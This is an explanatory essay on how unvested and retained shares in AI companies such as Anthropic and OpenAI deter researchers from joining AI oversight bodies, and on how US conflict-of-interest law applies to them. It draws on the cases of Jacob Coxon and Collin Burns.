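# Unvested and retained AI company shares as a barrier to joining oversight bodies

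## How AI company shares vest, and when owning them is a conflict of interest

AI companies pay their researchers partly in salary and partly in shares, which employees earn over several years of work. Governments and nonprofits have set up oversight bodies to evaluate these companies' systems, and they want to hire people who know how to build such systems. These bodies include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), which tests the most capable models, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator in California. A researcher who moves from a company to such a body usually loses the shares they have not yet earned and arrives still owning the rest.

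Oversight bodies can't easily avoid hiring from the companies. The Institute for Law & AI, in a report on how the US government could call in AI specialists during a crisis, found that most of the relevant expertise is outside government and that the government's own teams, including CAISI's, are small and overstretched. Equity is only one of the obstacles it lists. Security clearances can take several months to over a year and exclude non-citizens, and even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. Unlike a slow clearance, which delays people who have already decided to move, shares affect the decision itself.

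### From grant to ownership

Vesting is the process by which granted shares become the employee's own, usually in instalments while he or she stays employed. One form of grant, the restricted stock unit (RSU), is a promise to deliver one share when the vesting conditions are met. Another, the stock option, is a right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance, called the exercise price. *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt of Standardized Restricted* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets statutes for the executive branch, explains that an RSU turns into an actual share on its vesting date, while an option is worth only the difference between the exercise price and the market price. If the market price falls below the exercise price, the option is worth nothing.

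At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the distinction has become small. Employees' options have an average exercise price of $2.91, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026), and the company sold its shares at $83 when it listed on the stock exchange in November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) explains that most of the company's RSUs require four years of service and also depended on its registration for the listing taking effect. Until then, a researcher could work at Anthropic for years without receiving any shares from RSUs.

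For years, OpenAI had no ordinary shares to give staff because its business was a partnership under a nonprofit, with a cap on investors' returns. Staff instead received profit participation units, which were claims on part of the company's future profits. The units vested over time, much as shares do, and holders turned vested units into money mainly when OpenAI arranged a sale to outside investors. Ordinary stock replaced these units when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The Institute for Law & AI lists profit participation units with options and RSUs among the holdings that could create a conflict during government service. This seems right, since the holder gains when the company's prospects improve, whatever the legal form.

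Most grants vest over four years, and nothing vests until the employee has worked for an initial period, often a year, called the cliff. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes the standard version, in which the first 25% of the grant vests at the end of year one. Employees who leave normally forfeit whatever has not vested and receive nothing for it.

Suppose a company grants a researcher 48,000 RSUs that vest at 1,000 a month, with a one-year cliff. No shares vest until the end of the first year, when she receives 12,000 at once. Another 1,000 vest each month until the end of the fourth year. If she leaves after 18 months, she keeps 18,000 shares and loses 30,000. At $83 a share, she keeps $1,494,000 before tax and loses $2,490,000.

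If the same grant had been options with an exercise price of $2.91, she would lose 30,000 × ($83 − $2.91), or $2,402,700. She would also need $52,380 to buy her 18,000 vested shares, and many companies give departing employees only a few months to do so.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) describes a grant that closely follows this pattern. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, received 14 million options at $1.30 when he joined in 2024, with a quarter vesting after one year and the rest monthly over the next three. At the end of 2025 he still could not exercise 8,166,670 of them, or 28 months' worth of the four-year vesting. Each share was then valued at $17.66, so leaving that day would have cost him about $134 million in paper gains.

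### What a rising share price does

The value a leaver loses depends on the vesting schedule, which sets how many units are forfeited, and on the share price. Anthropic's share price rose steeply within a year. The $17.66 in Rao's case comes from the prospectus and predates any public market in the shares. In April 2026 the company completed a tender offer, in which selected holders could sell shares at $25.9136 each, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). The later prices come from the listing and from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

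| Date and share price | Value of the 18,000 shares kept | Value of the 30,000 units lost |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, $17.66 | $317,880 | $529,800 |
| April 2026, $25.9136 | $466,445 | $777,408 |
| Listing, November 2026, $83 | $1,494,000 | $2,490,000 |
| Low of 25 November 2026, $73.85 | $1,329,300 | $2,215,500 |
| Record of 3 December 2026, $122.18 | $2,199,240 | $3,665,400 |

A researcher 18 months into this grant in December 2026 would give up nearly seven times as much as someone at the same stage a year earlier. The effect is strongest for people who joined before the share price rose. Companies usually set a new grant by its dollar value, so a recent hire gets fewer units for the same package and has had less time for them to appreciate. Delaying departure by a month would bring another 1,000 shares, worth $83,000 at the listing price and $122,180 at the December record.

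The dates in the last two rows are eight days apart, and the sum forfeited differs by about $1.45 million. An oversight body that wanted to compensate a recruit for her loss would struggle even to budget for it.

Some companies have shortened or removed the cliff. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was ending the waiting period, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). xAI had made a similar change that summer. The aim, according to Nusca (2025) in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, was to let new employees take risks without fear of being dismissed before their first shares arrived. This recruiting measure helps a would-be evaluator only if she leaves within her first year. Without a cliff, the researcher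 in the example would keep 11,000 shares if she left after eleven months, compared with none under the standard terms. If she left after 18 months, she would lose 30,000 units with or without a cliff.

Waiting out the four years doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, because companies often make further grants, each with its own vesting schedule, while the first is still vesting. Anthropic approved more RSUs after June 2026. An employee who receives a new grant every year always has unvested shares to lose by leaving.

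### How much Anthropic's employees hold

Reports of Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 put the combined equity of its roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million each. NDTV Profit calculates the average by adding 1.77 billion outstanding options to 1.03 billion RSUs, multiplying by $83 and dividing by the headcount at the end of September.

The $232 billion total leaves out most of the founders' wealth. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) notes that the seven co-founders each hold between 230 and 240 million shares, worth $19 billion to $20 billion, which are not part of the total. The total does include the 1,717,000 unvested RSUs that Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and the president, each had at the end of 2025, but these are a very small part of it. It also leaves out shares that employees already own outright, for instance from options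 they exercised years ago, because it covers only outstanding awards. However, not all of those awards belong to the 5,300 people the total was divided by. Anthropic also grants RSUs to service providers who are not employees, and former staff probably hold some of the options.

Deducting the exercise price barely changes the total, since $2.91 on 1.77 billion options comes to about $5 billion. Excluding what the staff have not yet earned reduces it much more. According to the filing, holders of the 1.03 billion RSUs would not yet have met the service condition on the day of the listing, so about $85 billion of the total would be unvested. For the options, The Standard's *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* gives paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested. Three months earlier, the vested part was closer to half. Applying these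 proportions to the options at the $83 price leaves roughly $140 billion to $160 billion of the $232 billion unvested, including the RSUs. If all the staff resigned on the day of the listing, they would therefore forfeit most of what the headlines presented as a windfall.

Few employees hold close to the mean of $44 million. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports estimates from Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million, as many as 2,800 more than $10 million, and about 5,100 more than $1 million. If the 2,800 include the 600, the median employee holds a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the mean. (International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* gives the second figure as "another 2,800", which would make the median higher.) A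 few hundred early employees pull the mean up. Options granted through 2023 and still outstanding at the end of that year had an average exercise price of 52 cents. The workforce has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024, so most of the employees counted in the mean joined after that.

All these figures on distribution are uncertain. The research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million, far fewer than Hill's 5,100, but it included only vested equity and assumed a somewhat lower company valuation. Both firms used models, Reuters could not verify either estimate, and the filing doesn't give individual sums. An oversight body would need to know how much of a candidate's own grant has vested, which can't be determined from an average.

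### Two separate problems

Unvested equity deters people from changing jobs, whether or not any ethics rule applies. The researcher weighs a new post against the $2,490,000 in unvested shares she would forfeit, and may stay where she is. The evidence that this happens on a large scale is suggestive at best. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said that Anthropic had lost very few employees and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving. But he gave no numbers, his firm trades in such shares, and people also stay at a fast-growing company because they like the work or believe in it.

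Retained equity, meaning vested shares that a person still owns after leaving the company, creates a conflict of interest for someone who has already joined an oversight body. Say the researcher joins CAISI with her 18,000 shares and helps to test Anthropic's next model. If she reported a damaging finding and the $83 share price fell 10% as a result, she would lose $149,400. Even if she were entirely honest, outsiders would have reason to wonder whether the shares had influenced her work.

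As a grant vests, the number of shares she would keep on leaving rises and the number of unvested units she would lose falls. After 18 months she would keep 18,000 shares and lose 30,000 units. After 40 months she would keep 40,000 and lose 8,000. Leaving aside any later grants, the people with the longest experience inside a company therefore forfeit the least by leaving and bring the largest conflict of interest to an oversight body.

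A remedy for one problem can therefore make the other worse. Under continued vesting, an employee's shares keep vesting while she is on leave in another job. The researcher then loses nothing by moving, but her stake in the company grows by 1,000 shares for every month she spends in government. Making her sell all her shares on arrival removes the stake but makes taking the job more expensive for her.

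### The core US rule: section 208

US federal law deals with retained equity mainly through a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208. It prohibits officers and employees of the executive branch from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. It also covers special government employees, who are federal officials appointed to serve no more than 130 days in a 365-day period. It doesn't cover the staff of private evaluators and nonprofits. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules for the executive branch, defines most elements of the offence in its regulations.

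The official must participate *personally and substantially*. Personal participation means direct involvement, which includes actively supervising a subordinate who does the work. Participation is substantial when it matters to the outcome, even if it doesn't settle it, so a recommendation, advice or an investigation can be enough. A researcher who designs a test of a Claude model or interprets the results clearly meets this standard, but a colleague who only books the computing time probably does not.

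She must do so in a *particular matter*, one that focuses on the interests of specific persons or of a discrete and identifiable class of persons. Testing one company's model clearly qualifies. Writing a testing standard that would bind only the handful of companies at the frontier very likely does too, because those companies form an identifiable class. Advising on broad policy for a large and diverse group, such as how American employers should use AI, does not. This requirement excludes less of the work in AI oversight than it would elsewhere in government, because so much of that work concerns the same few firms.

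The regulations require the matter to have a *direct and predictable effect* on the financial interest. There must be a close causal link between the government's action and the interest, and a real, not speculative, possibility that the interest will gain or lose. An effect that reaches the shares only through the general economy doesn't count. The size of the gain or loss is irrelevant to this element, although the regulations separately exempt small holdings in listed companies. For a matter in which the company is a party, the ceiling for that exemption was $15,000 for many years, or about 180 Anthropic shares at the listing price, and the researcher has a hundred times that many.

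This element is harder to apply when she tests a rival's model. If she holds Anthropic shares and tests an OpenAI model, a finding that delays OpenAI's release might help Anthropic. An ethics official would have to decide case by case whether the link is close enough.

Finally, the law treats some other people's and organisations' interests as the official's own. These are the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner in a business, any organisation that the official serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee, and anyone with whom the official is negotiating, or has an arrangement, about a future job. A researcher who sells every share but is married to an Anthropic engineer with unvested RSUs still has a conflict. A researcher on unpaid leave from Anthropic is still its employee, so she has a conflict in any matter that affects the company's finances, even if she owns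 no shares. The list does not include unmarried partners, parents or adult children.

An official must know of the interest to breach § 208, but the law does not require a bribe, a biased decision or any actual profit. An official who knowingly held a disqualifying stake would breach it even by writing a fair test report. The penalties include fines and imprisonment. § 209 separately bans outside pay for government work.

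### Recusal, divestiture and waiver

An official with a disqualifying interest can comply in three ways. The first is recusal, which means staying out of any matter that could affect the official's own financial interests, as Section 208 requires, or a former employer. For a year after officials leave an employer, a separate ethics regulation normally keeps them out of matters in which that employer is a party, even if they own none of its shares. Recusal costs the official no money, and it works well when the company is marginal to the job. The Office of Legal Counsel assumed recusal when it advised on technologists who would come into government from large, diversified companies to work on discrete technology projects. Recusal does more harm at a testing centre, where it keeps the researcher who knows Claude best from working on Claude.

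Divestiture means selling or giving away an asset to end the conflict of interest it creates. An official who divests can then work on everything, unless a conflict remains through her family or a future employer. If she has to sell, a certificate of divestiture lets her postpone the capital gains tax. But unvested units normally can't be transferred, so an official who still has some must either give them up or stay recused. Restrictions on sales after a listing, such as those at Anthropic, can also delay the sale of vested shares. The Institute for Law & AI adds that divestment has little appeal for people who would serve only briefly. Based on the price table, someone who sold 18,000 Anthropic shares in the April 2026 tender to take a six-month post would have missed about $1.73 million in further gains by early December.

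A waiver is written permission to work on a matter despite having a financial interest in it. The official responsible for the appointment must grant it before the work begins, applying the tests set by the statute. With a waiver, the researcher could test Claude while keeping her 18,000 shares. Her findings could still make her richer or poorer, and the safeguard would be the judgement of the official who granted the waiver.

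## Jacob Coxon: leaving Anthropic before any shares vested

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 because he thought the leading AI companies were gambling with people's lives. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He left Anthropic after four months, with no vested shares. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, that employees there had to stay for six months before any shares vested.

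Coxon didn't leave for an oversight body, and no ethics rule restricted what he could own, so his case shows the cost of leaving without the complications of a government job. Because he still owned shares in OpenAI, it also shows how a stake in one AI company affects how people respond to someone who criticises the whole industry.

### What he gave up

Mills doesn't give the size of Coxon's grant, but suppose Anthropic had granted him $1 million in RSUs at the April 2026 tender price of $25.9136, vesting monthly over four years after a six-month cliff. He would have had about 38,600 units. In early November, about 4,800 would have met the service condition, worth about $400,000 at the listing price of $83. If he had resigned then, he would still have forfeited the other 33,800, worth about $2.8 million.

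If he had waited two more months, he would therefore have kept an eighth of the grant, but he would still have lost the other seven-eighths by leaving. Reports that he quit two months too early focus on the smaller loss.

Coxon left after four months. Under a standard one-year cliff, he would have been eight months short of his first shares. Under the terms OpenAI adopted in December 2025, which have no waiting period, he would have kept a twelfth of the same grant, worth about $267,000 at the listing price.

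The vesting details come from Coxon himself. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) repeats a remark by the website ORIENS that nobody had officially confirmed his employment at Anthropic. He very likely did work there, because Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly replied that "Jacob is correct here" about what the people building AI believe. Hubinger probably would not have answered that way if Coxon had invented the job.

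### The OpenAI shares he kept

Coxon confirmed to Mills that he still had equity in OpenAI, and he discussed it at Stanford University on 9 November. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, asked him there whether the shares might undermine his credibility on the dangers of AI. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" and that giving them up would help him take the moral high ground, but said that he liked money. He added that he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything. He hasn't disclosed the size of the stake.

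He changed his mind within days. By 19 November, when Agence France-Presse interviewed him outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company listed, he had promised the whole value of the shares to AI safety organisations. Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), the French version of the interview, quotes his pledge. He didn't name the recipients.

A pledge is weaker than divestiture because Coxon still owns the shares until he sells or transfers them, and an American official in his position would still have a financial interest under § 208. OpenAI was not yet a listed company, so he couldn't sell them on an exchange. The recipient also matters, because if he gave the proceeds to an organisation that later employed him, his employer's budget would depend partly on OpenAI's share price.

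His plans were still vague in November. He told AFP that he intended to work for a nonprofit. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) gives the possible field as AI safety research, while Boursorama gives it as foresight research. He doubted there was enough time for safety research to help and thought only political action would slow the companies down. At Stanford he had been less sure that he should have left, and had said he might go back to an AI company.

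### What giving up shares says about credibility

Coxon offered the forfeited equity as a reason to believe him. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. The remark addresses a common suspicion that warnings from inside AI companies about dangerously powerful systems advertise the product. Employees with shares would profit if the advertising worked, but Coxon would not, at least not through Anthropic.

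Such warnings may not raise a company's value. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the investor Azeem Azhar, who argued that an honest Anthropic would have to list the risk in its prospectus. That disclosure might put buyers off. The direction of the effect hardly matters for judging Coxon's motives, because he had no Anthropic shares and so would not gain or lose from a change in their price.

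The forfeiture is also evidence that he meant what he said, since someone who did not believe the warning would have had a good reason to wait until November. But the strength of that evidence depends on how much the money mattered to him. He kept an OpenAI stake that could be worth a lot if the company lists in 2027 as planned, and a pretraining researcher with his record could probably find another highly paid job. The same loss would be a much greater sacrifice for a colleague with no other assets.

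Coxon expects that highly dangerous systems could exist by the end of 2027. Whether he is right depends on how quickly AI can speed up AI research, and neither his sincerity nor his finances affect that. In November he said that a chart in Anthropic's investor presentation had been an important factor in his decision to leave. The chart shows pretraining efficiency rising from July 2024 to October 2026, on a logarithmic axis without numbers. A footnote describes the placement of the points as purely illustrative and based on internal approximations. According to Infobae, Omar Khattab of MIT thought the footnote left the chart with no content, while Thariq, who had worked on Claude Code at Anthropic until October, called the footnote ordinary legal wording.

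Coxon said he wished he could discuss the absolute figures but would keep to his confidentiality agreement. Outsiders therefore can't check his reading of the curve, and giving up the shares didn't change that. An oversight body with access to the figures could check it whether or not it trusted him.

In his reply, Hubinger, who was working for Anthropic at the time, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His statement supports Coxon's claim about what people in the industry believe, even though Hubinger hadn't resigned or forfeited anything to make it. Coxon's short stay at Anthropic limits what he could have seen. Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. They may have had less to lose by speaking, but they had much longer to learn how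 their company behaved.

When Coxon calls for the whole industry to slow down, he is more believable because he owns OpenAI shares and is arguing against his own financial interest. His criticism of Anthropic alone is more awkward. He has said that Anthropic should refuse to build AI that improves itself, and if it did refuse while OpenAI went ahead, OpenAI's shares might well rise. But he has also asked the two companies to coordinate and slow down together, so there is little reason to think he is trying to help OpenAI. A government tester with the same shares couldn't rely on that defence. Without a waiver, the tester would have to stay out of tests of OpenAI's models and ask an ethics official about tests of Anthropic's.

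### Evidence on vesting and departures

Coxon left despite his unvested shares, but we can learn little from his choice about how many colleagues stayed because of theirs. The best evidence on that comes from finance research on other kinds of employees.

Torsten Jochem, Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner (2018), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, studied chief executives whose stock options vested early. In the mid-2000s a new American accounting rule, FAS 123-R, required companies to record stock options as an expense. Options that had vested before a company adopted the rule were exempt, so hundreds of companies let options vest early. Their chief executives could then leave without forfeiting those options, and the rate at which they left voluntarily rose from 6% to 19%.

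The result is persuasive because the companies accelerated vesting to improve their accounts, not to influence who stayed. But it isn't a randomised experiment, since each board decided whether to accelerate vesting, and a board that wouldn't have minded losing its chief executive had less reason to hesitate. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that unvested options had been keeping about 13 in 100 chief executives from leaving, while 81 in 100 stayed after their options vested.

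The most relevant study for ordinary staff is *The Option to Quit* (2018), in which Serdar Aldatmaz, Paige Ouimet and Edward Van Wesep used US Census Bureau data to follow turnover at companies that made large, broad-based grants of options. Turnover fell after a grant. Because a company may grant options when it is thriving and people want to stay anyway, the researchers also looked at unexpected changes in the value of unvested options, and found evidence that the options themselves kept people from leaving. But in the third year turnover rose by about as much as it had fallen in total until then, which suggests that such grants mostly delay departures.

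Such a delay would still hurt an oversight body. The body might eventually hire the researcher, who would by then have more experience, but it would have to do without her until her shares vested. Further grants could prolong the delay.

Unvested shares very likely discourage AI researchers from leaving too, since forfeiting money deters people in most jobs. But the size of the effect among chief executives is much harder to apply to researchers. Chief executives have few equivalent posts to move to, and many who leave are retiring. AI researchers are mostly younger, and several companies compete to hire them, so they probably change employers more readily than chief executives, whatever their vesting schedules.

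The staff in the second study differ from AI researchers mainly in how much they held. For most employees, an option grant is a modest addition to salary. At Anthropic, the average holding at the listing was nearly $44 million, most of it unvested, so one would expect a stronger incentive to stay. But someone who already has several million dollars in vested shares may care less about the next million than an office worker cares about a few thousand. Neither study can show which effect is stronger.

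### Thinking Machines and the one-year cliff

Departures from Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, look at first like people leaving once their shares had vested. *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar* (Renbarger and Weber, 2026) reports that co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz quit in January 2026 to return to OpenAI, along with the researcher Sam Schoenholz. Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had left for Meta late in 2025.

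The dates of these departures fit poorly with the idea that people stayed until their first shares vested. The company launched publicly in February 2025, so a standard one-year cliff would have ended in February 2026 for anyone who joined at the launch. Tulloch left months before then, and Zoph and Metz left about a month before. However, some people may have started work before the launch, and founders' shares often vest on separate terms. A cliff could have affected when an individual left, but only personal start dates and contracts would show it.

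Renbarger and Weber suggest a simpler motive, that Zoph and Metz may have preferred the more certain rewards of a mature company to those of a start-up, even one seeking a valuation of up to $50 billion. There were also reports of a dispute between them and the start-up. Whatever their motive, the move is relevant to cliffs because OpenAI had ended its own waiting period the month before, so a researcher who joined in January could begin earning shares immediately.

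### Why a rival can replace the loss

Unvested equity does little to stop people from moving between AI companies because the new employer can replace it. The researcher with the 48,000-unit grant would forfeit $2,490,000 by leaving after 18 months, but a rival can offer her new RSUs of the same value, vesting over the next four years. The rival pays no cash when it makes the grant, and she receives the shares only if she stays. The new shares slightly dilute the stakes of existing shareholders. OpenAI, valued at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, could replace her whole loss with about 0.0002% of the company.

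Coxon had probably benefited from such an exchange. He had spent no more than about three years at OpenAI, so he would normally still have had unvested equity there and would have lost it when he moved to Anthropic. His Anthropic grant gave him something in return, but nobody replaced that grant when he resigned in September.

Competition between companies pushes these offers well beyond ordinary pay. Renbarger and Weber report that even Cursor, which makes a coding application, was offering eight-figure packages and had reportedly hired one intern for $20 million.

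An oversight body has no shares to grant, so it would have to replace the $2,490,000 in cash, which is more than twelve years' pay at $200,000 a year. A public institute would have to find that money in its budget and fit the payment into government pay rules. § 209 would bar her old company from making up the difference after she joined the US government. A nonprofit has more freedom over pay, but it would still need a donor willing to spend that much on one person. If it compensated her with shares in another AI company, she would have a new conflict of interest.

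The economist Paul Oyer argued in *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?* (2004) that companies give shares to ordinary staff partly because the value of shares tends to rise and fall with the offers that staff could get elsewhere. When investors become more optimistic about AI, the researcher's unvested shares gain value, but so do the grants that rival companies can offer her. The salary at a testing institute stays the same. She may therefore be as free as before to join a competitor, while a move to the institute becomes more expensive each month that the market rises.

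### Other reasons for staying

Even if all her shares had vested, she might turn the institute down, most obviously because of salary. Leaving would mean giving up years of future pay and new share grants, and no vesting arrangement for the shares she has already been granted would make up for that. A study that compared only total pay would confuse this loss with the loss of unvested shares.

Access to models and computing power also matters. Coxon specialised in pretraining, which at the frontier requires enormous computing resources that few organisations outside the companies have. A pretraining specialist who joined an evaluator would have to change the kind of work he did. If a researcher chooses a rival company such as OpenAI over a testing institute, it is therefore hard to tell whether her unvested shares influenced the decision, because the rival offers both a replacement grant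 and the computing power.

Some people also stay because they believe they can do more good inside. Coxon told the Stanford audience that he wasn't convinced he would have had less impact by staying and doing safety research. According to Fortune (2026), over 1,100 people who worked at the leading AI developers urged Washington in July 2026 to back tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders were among those who signed their open letter. The letter shows that employees can press for government action without resigning, but not how many of the signatories would have resigned if they had no shares to lose.

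Immigration rules add a separate obstacle for foreign staff. A researcher whose US visa depends on her employer needs a new sponsor when she leaves, usually within 60 days if she has an H-1B, the common visa for skilled workers. Many US government posts are open only to citizens. Coxon is British, so he would have had fewer options in the US government even if all his shares had vested.

The timing of departures offers one way to separate equity from these other motives. If unvested shares were holding many people back, more people should leave for oversight bodies just after large vesting dates, since salary, computing power and visas don't change on those days. The effect would be harder to see with monthly vesting, except at the end of a cliff or a four-year grant. Coxon resigned two months before his cliff, which goes against the pattern, but a single case like his could occur even if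 the pattern were strong.

No published study appears to measure moves from AI companies to oversight bodies, or how unvested equity affects them. The research on chief executives and ordinary staff makes a deterrent effect likely but does not show how large it is for AI company employees. A direct study would need each candidate's vesting schedule and records of job offers from bodies such as CAISI, the AI Security Institute and METR. The records would have to include declined offers, because data only on people who took the jobs would omit those whom the shares deterred.

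## Collin Burns: from Anthropic to the US testing centre

Unlike Coxon, Collin Burns moved from an AI company to a government oversight body. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI, the US AI testing centre, but replaced him within days. He reportedly gave up Anthropic shares to take the job. News reports attribute his removal to the Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic, and none mentions a financial conflict of interest.

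### Four days in April

The quarrel began before Burns's appointment, when Anthropic declined the Pentagon's request for unrestricted use of its technology and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released to only about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities. CAISI's work included assessing the national security risks of such models.

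According to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Burns started work on Monday 20 April and the White House pushed him out on Thursday 23 April. The Post's sources described private conversations and asked not to be named.

That same Thursday, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the Commerce Department had chosen Chris Fall, who ran the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

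Mitchell's account differs from the Post's on whether Burns had started the job. She wrote that the department changed its mind while he was "in the onboarding process", and a correction notes that her story had earlier said he would leave CAISI. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) followed her version and described him as "reportedly lined up" for the role. Later reports are closer to the Post's account. NDTV reported that he left less than a week after taking office, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a director whom the centre hired and fired within days.

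Both versions could be true, since new federal employees often spend their first days on paperwork and briefings. The Post's account is probably more reliable because it gives specific days, although the later reports may have repeated it. The difference matters legally because the conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees apply only once someone is employed. If Burns never formally started, those rules never applied to him, even if he had already given up shares to prepare for the job.

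### What happened to his shares

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, reportedly wrote that Burns had given up Anthropic equity before the company's listing. No published figure shows how much Burns forfeited, sold or kept.

The order of events would have mattered whatever the amount, because a researcher normally resigns and loses her unvested units before the government job begins. If the appointment then falls through, the company decides whether to restore them. The researcher with 48,000 RSUs from the earlier example would have forfeited units worth $777,408 at the April 2026 price. By comparison, four days' pay at $200,000 a year is about $3,000.

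The rise in Anthropic's share price gives some idea of how much giving up shares in April could have cost by November. The last funding round before Burns's appointment, the Series G of February 2026, valued the company at $380 billion. Tim Craig of DL News estimated that this made one share worth between $259 and $346. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83, which looks like a steep fall.

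A share split very likely explains the difference. The price in the April tender offer, $25.9136, is almost exactly a tenth of Craig's lower figure. This suggests that Anthropic later divided each share into ten, and that the tender used the price from the February round. On that basis:

$100 ÷ $25.9136 × $83 ≈ $320

Each $100 of shares at the February price was worth about $320 at the November offering price. If the February price was Craig's upper figure, $34.60 after adjusting for the split, each $100 was worth about $240.

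Comparing prices per share, rather than the company's total value, also accounts for dilution. If a company doubles in value but issues 10% more shares in the meantime, each existing share gains only about 82%.

The $320 illustrates how the share price grew and isn't an estimate of what Burns lost. It excludes tax and whatever he might have earned by investing the proceeds elsewhere. It also applies only if he could have kept the shares until November, which for the units he forfeited by resigning would have required staying at Anthropic until they vested. Gains on options grow at a different rate. At an exercise price of $2.91, each $100 of paper gain at the February price would have become about $348.

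The starting price is uncertain too. In the week after Burns's removal, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that Google had invested in Anthropic at a valuation of $350 billion, while the company was seeking new funding at more than $900 billion. If the higher valuation was closer to what the shares were worth in late April, $100 of shares would have grown to only about $135 by November, before allowing for dilution, and most of the increase since February would have come before he left the post. An official who had to sell that week could have received very different sums depending on the buyer.

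### The one-year rule on former employers

Even if Burns had disposed of every share, the impartiality regulation on former employers, 5 C.F.R. § 2635.502, would have restricted his work for a year. It treats a recent employer as a possible source of bias because an official may have friends there, hope to return, or have left on bad terms.

The regulation applies to a *particular matter involving specific parties*, such as a contract, an investigation or a test of one company's model. An official has a *covered relationship* with anyone she has worked for during the past year, including as a consultant or contractor. If that former employer is a party to the matter, or represents a party, she must ask whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality. If so, she should not take part unless the agency authorises it.

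The one-year restriction starts when the old job ends. If Burns left Anthropic in mid-April 2026, it would have lasted until mid-April 2027. His earlier work at OpenAI would have counted only if it had ended less than a year before the matter arose. Trump's first administration and Biden's both required political appointees to pledge to stay out of matters involving their former employers for two years, but Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

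The one-year rule is narrower than § 208, the criminal statute on financial interests, because it applies only to matters that involve a specific party. A testing standard for all frontier developers does not, so a director who had sold his Anthropic shares could normally help to write it. If he still held them, § 208 would very likely bar him from helping. The penalty for breaching the one-year rule is disciplinary action rather than prosecution.

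The table applies both rules to a director who left Anthropic in April 2026.

| Work | After selling all Anthropic shares | While still holding them |
|---|---|---|
| Testing Mythos | Needs authorisation | Needs a waiver |
| Negotiating with Anthropic over access to its models | Needs authorisation | Needs a waiver |
| Writing a standard for the few frontier developers | Normally allowed | Very likely needs a waiver |
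| Testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model | Normally allowed | Depends on the likely effect on Anthropic |
| Testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Normally allowed if he left OpenAI more than a year earlier | Depends on the likely effect on Anthropic |

An agency can authorise participation when the government's interest in having the official do the work outweighs the concern that a reasonable person might question the integrity of its programmes. The regulation lists six factors for the official who decides:

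- the nature of the relationship
- the effect of the matter on the former employer's finances
- the importance of the official's role, including how much discretion it involves
- the sensitivity of the matter
- the difficulty of giving the work to someone else
- any change to the official's duties that would reduce the doubt about impartiality

Such an authorisation can't override § 208, so a director who kept his shares would still need a waiver.

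### A director who could not test Claude

Without an authorisation, Burns would have had to stay out of much of CAISI's most important work in 2026. In the spring the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos. In June the government imposed export controls that led the company to take its most advanced models offline, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relays a Politico report that Fall was behind the discussions with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Burns could not have joined those discussions in the same post without an authorisation.

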